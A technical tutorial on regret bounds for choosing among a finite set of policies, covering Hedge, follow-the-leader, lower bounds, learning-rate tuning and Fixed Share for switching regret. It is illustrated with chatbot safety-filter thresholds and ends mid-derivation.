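# Regret bounds for choosing among a finite set of policies, and what remains of them when safety policies or their environment change

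## Policies, losses and regret

A regret bound is a mathematical guarantee for an algorithm, called the learner, that makes the same kind of decision many times, each time choosing a policy from a fixed list of N. The bound limits how much more the learner can lose in total than the single policy that turns out best over all the decisions. It needs no assumption about where the data come from, so it holds for every sequence of events, even one that an opponent has arranged to hurt the learner.

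The subject belongs to online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies algorithms that learn while they act. Researchers in this field usually call the N options "experts". An expert can be almost anything that produces a decision, and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, allow it to be a black box of unknown computing power. It can therefore be a safety policy, a rule that decides what an AI system may do, such as a filter threshold, a refusal rule or a rule for when to ask a human. Finite lists of such policies already exist. *RePolicy* (2026) describes a guard model that reads the record of an AI agent's actions, picks a policy from a written library, reads that policy in full and labels the record safe or unsafe. The guard picks a policy by what the case is about, whereas a learner of the kind that regret bounds cover picks by how each policy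 has performed so far.

### The game, round by round

The game lasts T rounds, and T is the horizon. In round t:

1. The learner gives each policy i a probability $p_{i,t}$. The N probabilities add up to one.
2. The environment, which means the users, their requests and whatever follows from them, determines a loss $\ell_{i,t}$ between 0 and 1 for every policy.
3. The learner draws one policy at random with those probabilities and applies it. Its expected loss for the round is $\sum_i p_{i,t}\,\ell_{i,t}$.
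4. The learner sees the losses and revises its probabilities.

Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, illustrate this with a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to split each wager among his friends according to how well they are doing. They assume nothing about the losses except their range. In each round, the losses may even depend on the learner's probabilities, but not on the random draw.

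The learner draws its policy at random so that an opponent who knows its rule cannot predict the pick. Suppose instead that the learner chooses between two policies by a deterministic rule. Each round, the opponent can give loss 1 to the policy the learner is about to pick and loss 0 to the other. After 10,000 rounds the learner has lost 10,000. The two policies have lost 10,000 between them, so the better one has lost at most 5,000. Under any such rule, the gap between the learner's loss and the better policy's loss is at least half the number of rounds.

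It also means that the learner's actual loss differs by chance from its expected loss. Over a long run, the difference per decision is small. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the actual total exceeds the expected total by no more than $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln(1/\delta)}$. For 10,000 rounds and 95 per cent confidence, that is about 122, or a little over 0.01 per decision.

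### Four filters

Suppose a company runs a chatbot and screens 10,000 requests. A classifier gives each request a risk score between 0 and 1, and the company has four filtering policies that differ only in the score at which they refuse: 0.9 (permissive), 0.7 (moderate), 0.5 (cautious) and 0.3 (strict). Letting a harmful request through incurs a loss of 1, refusing a harmless one incurs a loss of 0.2, and correct decisions incur no loss. These figures are invented.

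The loss has to count both harmful output let through and acceptable output blocked. If it counted only the first, a filter that refused everything would have zero loss. Better engineering cannot always eliminate both errors at once. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers language models that can write any text of finite length. It proves that a filtering program can block everything the rules forbid and let through everything they allow only if an algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it breaks the rules. For some precisely stated rules, no such algorithm exists. The theorem does not measure how often real filters err, but it is a good reason to make the trade-off explicit in the loss.

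This table shows the arithmetic over five rounds. The learner's probabilities, listed from permissive to strict, are picked by hand and shift away from policies that have done badly.

| Round | Request and risk score | Permissive | Moderate | Cautious | Strict | Learner's probabilities | Learner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful, 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 |
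| 2 | harmless, 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 3 | harmful, 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 4 | harmless, 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.16 |
| 5 | harmful, 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.10 |
| Total | | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | | 0.97 |

In round 3, for instance, the permissive and moderate filters both let a harmful request through. The learner had given them weights of 0.1 and 0.3, so its loss is 0.4.

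The cautious filter has the smallest total, 0.2. The learner's static regret is its own total minus that one: 0.97 − 0.2 = 0.77. In symbols,

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_{i,t}\,\ell_{i,t}\;-\;\min_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{i,t}.$$

A learner that had kept all four probabilities at 0.25 would have had a loss of 1.15 and a regret of 0.95. Which filter is best depends on the loss assigned to each kind of mistake as well as on the requests. If the loss for a wrong refusal is raised from 0.2 to 1, the moderate and cautious filters tie at 1.0.

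The subtracted term is the comparator, the standard against which regret measures the learner. In static regret, it is one policy, chosen in hindsight and kept throughout. In switching regret, it is a sequence of policies with a limited number of switches. An operator who had used the cautious filter for three rounds and the moderate one for the last two would have lost nothing, and the learner's regret against that sequence, which has one switch, is 0.97. A learner that had made the same switch would have had a static regret of −0.2, because a learner that changes policies can lose less than any single policy on the list. The comparator can also be one policy that the operator trusts and names in advance, as in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026), where regret to that baseline must stay almost constant as the rounds go by.

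### What small regret is worth

A regret of 0.77 over five rounds, about 0.15 per decision, is poor, but five rounds give a learner little time to improve. The theory concerns long runs, where the goal is sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than T, so that $R_T/T$ goes to zero. Regret equal to $\sqrt{T}$ would be 100 after 10,000 decisions and 1,000 after a million, so the average would fall from 0.01 to 0.001 even as the total rose. Regret of 0.01 for every decision is linear. It is also 100 after 10,000 decisions, but it reaches 10,000 after a million because the average stays at 0.01.

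Exponential weights, a simple rule for revising the probabilities, achieves sublinear regret. With the four filters, it keeps the regret over 10,000 decisions below about 84 for any sequence of requests.

A regret bound limits only how much more the learner loses than the best policy on the list, so a system can satisfy the bound and still be unsafe. Suppose the classifier is bad and the best of the four filters loses an average of 0.3 per decision, or 3,000 over 10,000 decisions. A learner with zero regret also loses 3,000, which could mean answering 3,000 harmful requests. If somebody could have written a fifth filter that loses only 0.05 per decision, the bounds for the original four would not account for it. Adding that filter to the list lowers the comparator's loss from 3,000 to 500, so the learner's regret rises from zero to 2,500 although its loss is unchanged. Regret theory helps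 an operator choose well from a list, but it doesn't establish whether the list contains a good policy, which is often the larger question for safety.

### What the learner sees, and what its choices alter

The table assumes that the learner sees all four losses after every round, which is called full feedback. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls the problem under this condition online learning with experts. The company has full feedback if human reviewers later label every request harmful or harmless, because the label and the risk score together determine the loss of each threshold. Under partial feedback, usually called bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the policy it used. The name comes from the slot machine, where pulling one arm reveals nothing about what the others would have paid. A company without reviewers has bandit feedback at best,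 because when the strict filter refuses a request, nobody observes what would have happened if the permissive one had let it through.

An environment is oblivious if the learner's choices do not affect later losses. The whole table of losses could then have been written down before round 1, even though nobody had seen it. In a reactive environment (also called "adaptive" or "nonoblivious" in the literature), the losses in round t may depend on the policies the learner used in rounds 1 to t − 1. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi consider obliviousness a fair assumption for weather forecasting, since forecasts do not affect the weather, but obviously not for the stock market.

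Regret means something different when the environment reacts to the policy in use. The cautious filter's total of 0.2 is computed on the five requests that actually arrived. If those requests would have arrived anyway, the company would have lost 0.2 by using that filter from the start. But if the sender in round 3, on meeting the cautious filter every time, would have reworded the request until it scored 0.45, the filter would have let it through, and 0.2 would be the total for a history that could not have occurred. Both *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) and *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) remark that regret has a clear meaning mainly when the environment is oblivious. The bound can still hold in a reactive environment. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that if a learner sets its probabilities from past outcomes alone, a bound on its expected regret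 in an oblivious environment carries over to a reactive one. It still bounds the gap to a total computed on the recorded requests. Policy regret replaces that total with what the comparator would have lost had it been in force.

### Four things that "non-stationary" can mean

"Non-stationary" is the usual word for a problem that changes over time, and people apply it to situations that call for quite different mathematics. A safety policy may face all of these:

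- The losses change. Users bring new topics and attackers bring new techniques, so a threshold that cost little in spring may be letting a good deal through by autumn.
- The environment reacts to the policy in force. People who want a forbidden answer probe the filter they actually face and reword whatever it refuses.
- Someone rewrites the policies. Operators edit their rules after an incident or a new law and retrain the classifier behind the scores, so that "cautious" in June and "cautious" in July can be two different filters under one name.
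- The learner stops updating. A company may freeze the probabilities at release because that version is the only one it has tested.

A static regret bound still holds when losses change, because it does not require them to stay the same. But the best single policy becomes a weaker standard, since there may be no policy that is good throughout. Freezing the learner's probabilities is more serious, because its loss is then a fixed weighted average of the four filters' losses. If one filter consistently loses less than that average by a steady margin, the regret grows in proportion to T.

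### Where the setting comes from

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi trace the problem to James Hannan and David Blackwell's work on repeated games in the 1950s. Hannan devised a randomised strategy whose average regret per round tends to zero, a property textbooks still call Hannan consistency. Computer scientists took up the problem again around 1990 through learning theory. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, report 1992, journal version 1994) considers a pool of prediction algorithms in which one is good but nobody knows which.

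Their starting point was an older method for the case in which some member of the pool never errs. The method follows the majority and strikes out every member that gets a prediction wrong. Each mistake by the majority removes at least half of those remaining, so a pool of N members allows at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes: two, for four filters. In practice every filter errs sooner or later, and striking out would then empty the pool. Littlestone and Warmuth therefore keep every member and, when the weighted vote turns out wrong, multiply the weight of each member that voted wrongly by a factor β below 1. If the best member makes $m^*$ mistakes, the number m that the weighted vote makes satisfies

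$$m\le\frac{\log_2 N+m^*\log_2(1/\beta)}{\log_2\!\big(2/(1+\beta)\big)}.$$

With four filters, β = ½ and a best filter that errs 500 times, the bound is 1,209 mistakes. The number of filters has little effect on it, but the best filter's errors are multiplied by about 2.4. A bound of this form cannot guarantee sublinear regret when the best policy keeps making mistakes at a steady rate. Littlestone and Warmuth also gave a randomised version, whose long-run mistake rate can be made arbitrarily close to the best policy's, and a variant for sequences in which different policies are best in different stretches.

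Freund and Schapire then moved from right-or-wrong predictions to arbitrary losses between 0 and 1. They called their algorithm Hedge and proved that its "net loss", their term for static regret, grows no faster than a constant times $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's 2006 book brought this work together with results that game theorists and information theorists had found separately and described in their own terms. The setting has changed little since then. Twenty years after the book, *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* still opens with a learner, a pool of experts and the aim of keeping cumulative regret small.

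## Exponential weights with a fixed set of policies

Follow-the-leader, the obvious rule for choosing among the filters, can fail badly. In every round, it uses the filter with the smallest total loss so far. Kandasamy's *Online learning* gives an example with two policies, A and B. In round 1, A loses 0.5 and B loses nothing. From then on, B loses 1 in every even round and A loses 1 in every odd round. B has the smaller total after round 1, so the learner uses B in round 2 and loses 1. A's total is now lower by 0.5, so the learner uses A in round 3 and loses 1 again. This pattern continues, so over T rounds the learner loses at least T − 1, while the better policy loses at most T/2. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner loses at least 9,999 and the better policy loses 4,999.5.

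Losses like these can arise without an elaborate attack. If the company counts a wrong refusal as a loss of 1 and every request scores 0.6, alternating between harmless and harmful requests gives the cautious and moderate filters these losses, except for the half point at the start.

Kandasamy notes that follow-the-leader works quite well if the losses in each round are drawn independently from one distribution, because the best policy soon takes the lead and keeps it. But the rule puts all its probability on the current leader, even when the lead is only half a point. Exponential weights instead moves probability towards the leader gradually.

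### The rule

Exponential weights, or Hedge, gives policy i in round t the probability

$$p_{i,t}=\frac{e^{-\eta L_{i,t-1}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{-\eta L_{j,t-1}}},$$

where $L_{i,t-1}$ is the total loss of policy i over the first t − 1 rounds. The positive number η is the learning rate, and it determines how strongly the learner reacts to losses. In practice the learner keeps one weight for each policy. All weights start at 1, and after each round the learner multiplies every weight by $e^{-\eta\times\text{loss}}$. Dividing the weights by their sum gives the next probabilities. Littlestone and Warmuth's factor β did the same job for right-or-wrong predictions, with $\beta=e^{-\eta}$. If η is close to zero, the learner hardly learns at all, and if η is very large, the rule turns into follow-the-leader.

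For four filters and 10,000 requests, the theory below gives a learning rate of about 0.033. After the five requests in the earlier table, the permissive, moderate, cautious and strict filters have lost 3.0, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.4. Hedge would then use them with probabilities 0.235, 0.251, 0.258 and 0.256, which are still nearly equal. But a filter that has lost 100 more than the leader has 1/28 of the leader's weight, and one that has lost 200 more has about 1/780.

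On the alternating sequence, neither policy is ever more than half a point ahead, so Hedge keeps both probabilities close to one half. With the recommended learning rate for two policies, about 0.024, its total loss over 10,000 rounds is about 5,029. Its regret is about 30, compared with about 5,000 for follow-the-leader.

### The proof

The weight of policy i after round t is $w_{i,t}=e^{-\eta L_{i,t}}$, and $W_t$ is the sum of all N weights. Every weight starts at 1, so $W_0=N$. The proof in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi bounds the logarithm of $W_T/W_0$ from below by the best policy's loss and from above by the learner's loss, then compares the two bounds.

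1. The lower side. Let $L^*_T$ be the total loss of the best policy. The sum $W_T$ contains that policy's weight and no negative terms, so $W_T\ge e^{-\eta L^*_T}$. Taking logarithms,

$$\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0}\ \ge\ -\eta L^*_T-\ln N.$$

2. One round. The probabilities in round t are the weights after round t − 1 divided by their sum, so

$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\ell_{i,t}}.$$

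This is the average of $e^{-\eta X}$, where X is the loss of a policy drawn with the learner's probabilities.

3. The upper side. Hoeffding's lemma states that if a random variable X always lies between a and b, then for every number s

$$\ln \mathbb{E}\,e^{sX}\ \le\ s\,\mathbb{E}X+\frac{s^2(b-a)^2}{8}.$$

Here s = −η, the range is 1, and the mean of X is the learner's expected loss in round t, written $\hat\ell_t$. Hence

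$$\ln\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}\ \le\ -\eta\hat\ell_t+\frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

4. All rounds together. Adding this inequality over the T rounds makes the intermediate weights cancel. If $\hat L_T$ is the learner's total expected loss,

$$\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0}\ \le\ -\eta\hat L_T+\frac{\eta^2T}{8}.$$

5. Comparison. The lower bound cannot exceed the upper bound, so $-\eta L^*_T-\ln N\le-\eta\hat L_T+\eta^2T/8$. Rearranging and dividing by η gives

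$$R_T=\hat L_T-L^*_T\ \le\ \frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The 8 in Hoeffding's lemma comes from a bound on variance. If all policies had the same loss in a round, the total weight would be multiplied by exactly $e^{-\eta\hat\ell_t}$, with no extra term. When the losses differ, the extra term is roughly $\eta^2/2$ times the variance of $X$. That variance is at most 1/4 because $X$ lies between 0 and 1, which gives the $\eta^2/8$.

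The term (ln N)/η arises because the best policy is not known in advance. Rakhlin's *Online Methods in Machine Learning* starts from this term, replacing the maximum of N numbers with a smooth "soft-max", the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, divided by η. The soft-max exceeds the maximum by at most (ln N)/η, and by exactly that much when all N numbers are equal. The proof then works backwards from the last round. Removing a round adds a fixed multiple of η to the bound, whatever the losses in that round were, so the bound holds whether the losses are random or chosen by an opponent.

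### Setting the learning rate

A small η makes ln N/η large, because the learner takes long to leave bad policies. A large η makes ηT/8 large, because the learner overreacts to differences that may reverse. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, which gives

$$R_T\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

For N = 4 and T = 10,000, η is about 0.033 and each term is about 41.6, so the regret is at most about 83, or 0.008 per decision. If the cautious filter turned out best with a total loss of 600, the learner's expected loss would be at most about 683, even if an attacker had arranged the requests.

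The learning rate η need not be tuned exactly, because doubling or halving it raises the bound by a quarter, to 104. But setting η to 1 would raise the bound to more than 1,250.

Other texts give the same formula with a larger constant. Kandasamy proves $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$, about 235 in the example, using a smaller learning rate and a cruder inequality than Hoeffding's. That inequality retains the squared losses, which he needs later for bandit feedback. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove $\sqrt{2T\ln N}$, about 167, with a more general argument that also covers weights that are not exponential. These differences come from the proofs, so comparing algorithms by their published constants can mislead.

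The next table shows how the bound depends on the number of policies and decisions, with the average per decision in brackets.

| Policies | 10,000 decisions | 20,000 decisions | 1,000,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83 (0.0083) | 118 (0.0059) | 833 (0.0008) |
| 16 | 118 (0.0118) | 167 (0.0083) | 1,177 (0.0012) |
| 100 | 152 (0.0152) | 215 (0.0107) | 1,517 (0.0015) |
| 1,000,000 | 263 (0.0263) | 372 (0.0186) | 2,628 (0.0026) |

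Doubling T raises the bound by a factor of √2, from 83 to 118, but the average per decision falls. Squaring N doubles ln N, which also raises the bound by a factor of √2, but the number of decisions stays the same, so the average rises.

Because the bound grows slowly with N, the company can list 100 evenly spaced thresholds instead of guessing four good ones, and the bound rises only from 83 to 152. Rakhlin recommends this method for any parameter that nobody knows how to set, provided that nearby values give similar losses. Otherwise, the best threshold might lie between two grid points and do much better than either. But the work per round grows in proportion to N, because the learner updates every weight.

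### No algorithm does much better in the worst case

No algorithm can avoid the $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ in Hedge's regret bound, as an example with coins shows. Suppose that in each round, a separate fair coin toss sets each policy's loss to 0 or 1. Past tosses carry no information about future ones, so every learner has an expected loss of 1/2 per round and T/2 in total.

Each policy's total is also T/2 on average, but it varies with a standard deviation of $\sqrt T/2$, which is 50 for 10,000 rounds. The luckiest policy therefore ends up below T/2. When T is large, the totals follow a normal distribution closely, and when N is also large, the smallest of N independent normal variables lies about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations below the mean. The expected regret of any learner is then about

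$$\frac{\sqrt T}{2}\cdot\sqrt{2\ln N}=\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}},$$

which is exactly the guarantee for Hedge. This is an average over random sequences, and an average cannot exceed the largest value, so for every learner some particular sequence causes at least this much regret. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi make the argument rigorous and show that the ratio of the lower bound to the upper bound approaches 1 when first T and then N goes to infinity.

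The coin example also shows that a learner can have large regret without having chosen badly. No policy here is better than another, but regret compares the learner with whichever one turned out to be luckiest.

With only four policies, the two bounds leave a gap. The smallest of four normal variables lies on average only 1.03 standard deviations below the mean, so coin tosses force a regret of about 51, against the guarantee of 83. The true worst case lies between these numbers. Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang (2019), in *Finite-Time 4-Expert Prediction Problem*, found it for long games by treating the problem as a game between the learner and an opponent and solving the differential equation that describes the game in the limit. If both play optimally, the regret is close to

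$$\frac12\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,\sqrt T\approx0.627\sqrt T,$$

or about 63 over 10,000 rounds. The optimal opponent ranks the policies by their totals so far and tosses a coin to decide whether the odd-ranked or the even-ranked ones do well in the next round. The learner's best reply is to use each policy with the probability that it will be in the lead at the end if the opponent continues in this way.

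Researchers long conjectured that this opponent's strategy, called the comb, was the best attack for any number of policies. Calder and Drenska (2026) prove in *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem* that with five policies, the opponent does at least as well everywhere, and usually better, by playing the first- and third-ranked policies against the other three. The worst-case regret is then about $0.692\sqrt T$, or 69 over 10,000 rounds, where Hedge guarantees at most 90. Exact solutions were previously known only for up to four policies. Calder and Drenska checked their solution of the equation with the proof assistant Lean, but the check doesn't cover the earlier theorem that links the equation to the actual game.

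An operator has little to gain by replacing Hedge with the optimal strategy for four filters, which could lower the regret bound by about 20 over 10,000 decisions, or 0.002 per decision. A substantial improvement requires data that are easier than the worst case or a better list of policies.

### When nobody knows how long it will run

The recommended learning rate depends on T, but a company rarely knows how many requests it will screen before it changes its system. One remedy, the doubling trick, divides time into periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. At the start of each period, the learner resets all weights and tunes η to that period's length. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that this multiplies the bound by at most 3.41, which gives about 284 after 10,000 rounds. Much of this increase is unnecessary, because it comes from discarding everything learned so far at each restart.

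Lowering the learning rate gradually works better. With $\eta_t=2\sqrt{\ln N/t}$ in round t, the regret is at most $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ at every T. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2019) restates this bound from earlier work. For the four filters, the bound is 118 after 10,000 decisions, which is √2 times the bound for a known horizon. The learning rate falls from about 2.4 in the first round to about 0.024 in round 10,000.

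Some rules have no learning rate. In one that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi analyse, each policy's probability is proportional to the learner's regret against it so far, or zero if the learner is beating it. The rule's regret is at most $\sqrt{TN}$, which is 200 in the example. That is tolerable for four policies, but with 100 policies the bound would be 1,000, compared with 215 for Hedge with a falling learning rate.

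### When the best policy loses little

A good filter may go wrong on very few requests. The standard bound ignores this, because Hoeffding's lemma charges η²/8 for every round, including rounds in which nothing went wrong. For losses between 0 and 1 there is another inequality,

$$\ln \mathbb{E}\,e^{-\eta X}\ \le\ -(1-e^{-\eta})\,\mathbb{E}X,$$

whose right-hand side is proportional to the expected loss. With this in step 3, the rest of the proof goes through as before and gives

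$$\hat L_T\ \le\ \frac{\eta L^*_T+\ln N}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi then set $\eta=\ln\!\big(1+\sqrt{2\ln N/L^*_T}\big)$ and obtain

$$R_T\ \le\ \sqrt{2L^*_T\ln N}+\ln N.$$

This bound depends on the best policy's loss instead of the horizon. If the best filter loses 50 in total over 10,000 requests, the regret is at most about 13, compared with 83 under the standard bound. The learning rate is about 0.21, roughly six times the earlier rate. If the best filter loses nothing, the regret is at most ln 4, or about 1.4, for any number of requests.

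The operator can't use $L^*_T$ to set η in advance because it is known only at the end. Setting η = 1 guarantees a total loss of at most $1.58\,(L^*_T+\ln N)$. The resulting bound on regret is 31 if the best filter loses 50, which is still good, but more than 1,700 if it loses 3,000. Adjusting η as the smallest total loss so far grows is safer, but it roughly doubles the leading term of the regret bound, from about 12 to about 24 in the example. When the best policy loses more than about a quarter of T, the small-loss bound is no better than the standard one.

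### When one policy is better by a steady margin

Suppose now that the losses in each round are an independent draw from one fixed distribution, and that the best policy's expected loss is lower than that of every other policy by at least a gap Δ. Any sensible learner should eventually settle on that policy and stop accumulating regret. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that Hedge with the falling rate $\eta_t=2\sqrt{\ln N/t}$ does so. For three or more policies, its expected regret against the policy with the lowest expected loss satisfies

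$$\mathcal R_T\ \le\ \frac{4\ln N+25}{\Delta}\qquad\text{for every }T.$$

The proof divides the run into two phases. In the first, which lasts about $\ln N/\Delta^2$ rounds, noise can hide which policy is best. Applying the worst-case bound to this phase gives a regret of order $\ln N/\Delta$. In the second, the best policy's lead grows in proportion to $t$ while the learning rate falls only as $1/\sqrt t$, so their product grows as $\sqrt t$. The other policies' weights therefore shrink so fast that the regret from all later rounds adds up to a finite amount.

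The constants matter in practice. For four filters with a gap of 0.1, the bound is about 305. Over 10,000 decisions, the worst-case bound for the same algorithm is only 118, so assuming independent draws does not improve the guarantee. The assumption helps at that horizon only if the gap exceeds about 0.26. Over a million decisions, the worst-case bound is 1,177, so the bound of 305 is an improvement. Mourtada and Gaïffas also show that no algorithm can improve on the order $\ln N/\Delta$. Their lower bound, $\ln N/(256\Delta)$, is only about 0.05 in this example, so it shows how the regret scales but not how large it is.

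The way the operator sets the learning rate can greatly affect regret, even in an easy case where one filter never loses and three always lose 1. With the fixed rate of 0.033, Hedge needs well over 100 rounds to drop the bad filters and has a regret of about 42. With the falling rate, its regret is about 1.5, because the rate starts high and one or two rounds are enough to tell the filters apart. A longer horizon makes the fixed rate smaller, and Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that its regret in this case keeps growing as $\sqrt T$. The doubling trick's regret also grows as $\sqrt T$ in this case.

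Simulations agree with the theory. Mourtada and Gaïffas ran ten policies, one with an error rate of 0.3, two with 0.4 and seven with 0.5. Hedge with a falling rate levelled off at a small regret, close to follow-the-leader's, while the fixed rate and the doubling trick did clearly worse. They recommend the falling rate even when T is known. That seems right for a safety filter, since the falling rate weakens the worst-case guarantee by a factor of √2 but can greatly reduce regret on easy data.

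Independent draws are a strong assumption for a system that people attack, but the result also holds if, from some round on, one policy's total loss through round $t$ is at least $\Delta t$ below every other policy's. The bound then has an extra term of order $\ln(1/\Delta)/\Delta$ and another for the rounds before the lead is established. If no such lead appears, the worst-case bound still applies.

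The method can perform poorly when filter thresholds are closely spaced. Filters with thresholds of 0.50 and 0.51 treat nearly every request alike, so the gap between them may be only 0.001, and the gap-based bound for 100 such filters exceeds 43,000. The two should still be easy to compare, because they are tested on the same requests and most of the noise in their losses cancels. A higher learning rate could separate them sooner without much risk. Hedge with a falling rate cannot use a higher rate in such cases, and Mourtada and Gaïffas construct a case in which its regret grows as $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ while that of more adaptive algorithms stays of order ln N. Squint and Adapt-ML-Prod are two such adaptive algorithms, and their bounds depend on how much the learner's losses differ from those of each policy.

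### From expected loss to actual loss

All these bounds concern the learner's expected loss. To bound the actual regret, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi add the earlier allowance for the chance in the learner's draws. With probability at least 1 − δ, the actual regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}+\sqrt{\frac T2\ln\frac1\delta}.$$

For the four filters and 95 per cent confidence, the regret bound is about 206, or 0.021 per decision. Most of it comes from the random draws.

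The allowance for chance is much smaller when losses are rare, because the learner's total loss then varies less. Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance of the losses into account, replaces T in the second term with a multiple of the learner's expected total loss. If the best filter loses 50 and η is set for that loss, the expected regret is at most 13 and chance adds at most about 22. The company can be 95 per cent confident that its actual loss will stay below about 86.

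### What the proof used

The worst-case proof relied on these conditions:

- The list of policies is finite. The total weight starts at N, and this is where ln N comes from. The weights can also start unequal. If policy i starts with a share $\pi_i$ of the total, the regret against it is at most $\ln(1/\pi_i)/\eta+\eta T/8$, so even an infinite list can have a guarantee, though a weak one for policies with a tiny share.
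- Losses lie within a known range. Hoeffding's lemma needs this. If losses can reach M instead of 1, the learner divides them by M and the bound becomes M times larger, which can make it useless when M stands for a rare disaster.
- The learner sees the loss of every policy after every round, because it has to update every weight. Exp3, an algorithm for bandit feedback, applies the same rule to estimated losses and has a larger regret bound.
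- The comparator is one policy, the same in all T rounds. The lower side of the proof keeps only that policy's final weight. A policy that starts badly and later becomes the best may by then have almost no weight, and Fixed Share guards against this by spreading a little weight over all policies again after each round.
- The learner goes on updating until the end. Step 2 equates the shrinking of the total weight with an average under the learner's current probabilities, and that equation fails once someone freezes them.

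## When the best policy changes over time

Static regret is a weak test when no single policy is good throughout. Suppose the four filters face 10,000 requests and a wrong refusal counts as a loss of 1. The first 5,000 requests are harmless but score 0.8, so only the permissive filter (A) allows them. It loses nothing, while the other three lose 1 on each request. Attackers then learn to word harmful requests so that they score 0.4, and the last 5,000 requests are all of this kind. Only the strict filter (B) refuses them, so it loses nothing while the other three lose 1 on each.

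Hedge, with the learning rate of 0.033 recommended for this horizon, loses about 42 in the first half while it finds A and about 4,979 in the second, for a total of about 5,021. Since A and B have each lost 5,000, its static regret is about 21, within the guarantee of 83. But an operator who switched from A to B when the attackers changed their wording would have lost nothing, so Hedge's regret against that sequence is about 5,021. Almost all of that loss consists of harmful requests that Hedge let through after the change.

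### Why Hedge recovers so slowly

By round 5,000, B has lost 5,000 and A has lost nothing, so B's weight is about exp(−166) times A's, or roughly 10^−72. From round 5,001 on, A loses 1 in each round and B loses nothing. The ratio then rises as fast as it fell, and B needs 5,000 rounds to reach the same weight as A. Even 4,900 rounds after the change, Hedge assigns B a probability of only about 3 per cent.

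A higher learning rate doesn't help. It speeds up the recovery but also deepens the fall, and B overtakes A only when their total losses are equal, whatever the rate. Hu (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share*, stresses that this slowness is a property of the algorithm, not the result of a loose proof.

Discarding old results does help when the best policy changes. The doubling trick, which looked wasteful when the best policy stayed the same, resets all weights at round 4,096. B then has to make up a deficit of only 905 and overtakes A around round 5,905. But resets on a fixed schedule come at a useful moment only by luck. A better method discounts earlier results a little after every round.

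### Switching regret and Fixed Share

Switching regret makes the demand precise. Its comparator is the best sequence of policies $i_1,\dots,i_T$ with at most S changes:

$$R_T(S)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat\ell_t-\min_{i_1,\dots,i_T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{i_t,t}.$$

With S = 0, this is static regret. An operator can compute the comparator from a log of losses after the run. For each round, policy and number of changes so far, a program stores the smallest total loss of any sequence of policies that ends there. It computes each entry from the previous round's entries, either keeping the same policy or switching from the best other policy, which uses one more change. Hu shows that the number of steps is proportional to T × S × N, which is 400,000 for the four filters and ten changes.

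Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced the standard algorithm for this problem, Fixed Share, in *Tracking the Best Expert* (1998). It adds one step to Hedge. After each round, the learner first reweights its current probabilities by the latest losses, as Hedge does. Call the results $v_{i,t+1}$. It then takes a small fraction α from every policy and divides the proceeds equally among all N:

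$$p_{i,t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,v_{i,t+1}+\frac{\alpha}{N}.$$

(In the original version, each policy gives its share only to the other N − 1, which is the same rule with a slightly different α.) No probability can now fall below α/N. In the example, with α = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.102, B's probability is about 0.00026 at the start of the second half and exceeds A's after about 75 rounds instead of 5,000. Fixed Share loses about 97 over the whole run, compared with 5,021 for Hedge.

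### Deriving the bound

The bound follows from treating every possible sequence of policies as a single policy and applying the earlier result for Hedge with unequal starting weights. Hu gives the full proof, and Koolen and de Rooij's *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) uses the same idea to describe a family of tracking algorithms.

1. Over 10,000 rounds, four filters allow 4 to the power of 10,000 sequences, a number with more than 6,000 digits. Imagine running Hedge on all of them. If they all started with equal weight, the term ln N in the bound would become 10,000 × ln 4, or about 13,863, and the guarantee would be a worthless 8,326.

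2. So the sequences start with unequal weights, and those with few changes get more. To set the weights, draw a sequence at random: pick the first policy with probability 1/N each, and before every later round keep the current policy with probability 1 − α or draw afresh from all N with probability α. The starting weight of a sequence is its chance of coming up in this way. Each change in it contributes a factor of α/N, and each round without a change contributes at least 1 − α. A sequence with S changes therefore has a starting weight π of at least

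$$\frac1N\left(\frac{\alpha}{N}\right)^{S}(1-\alpha)^{T-1-S}.$$

3. Hedge's regret against an option with starting weight π is at most $\ln(1/\pi)/\eta+\eta T/8$. Inserting the weight from step 2 gives
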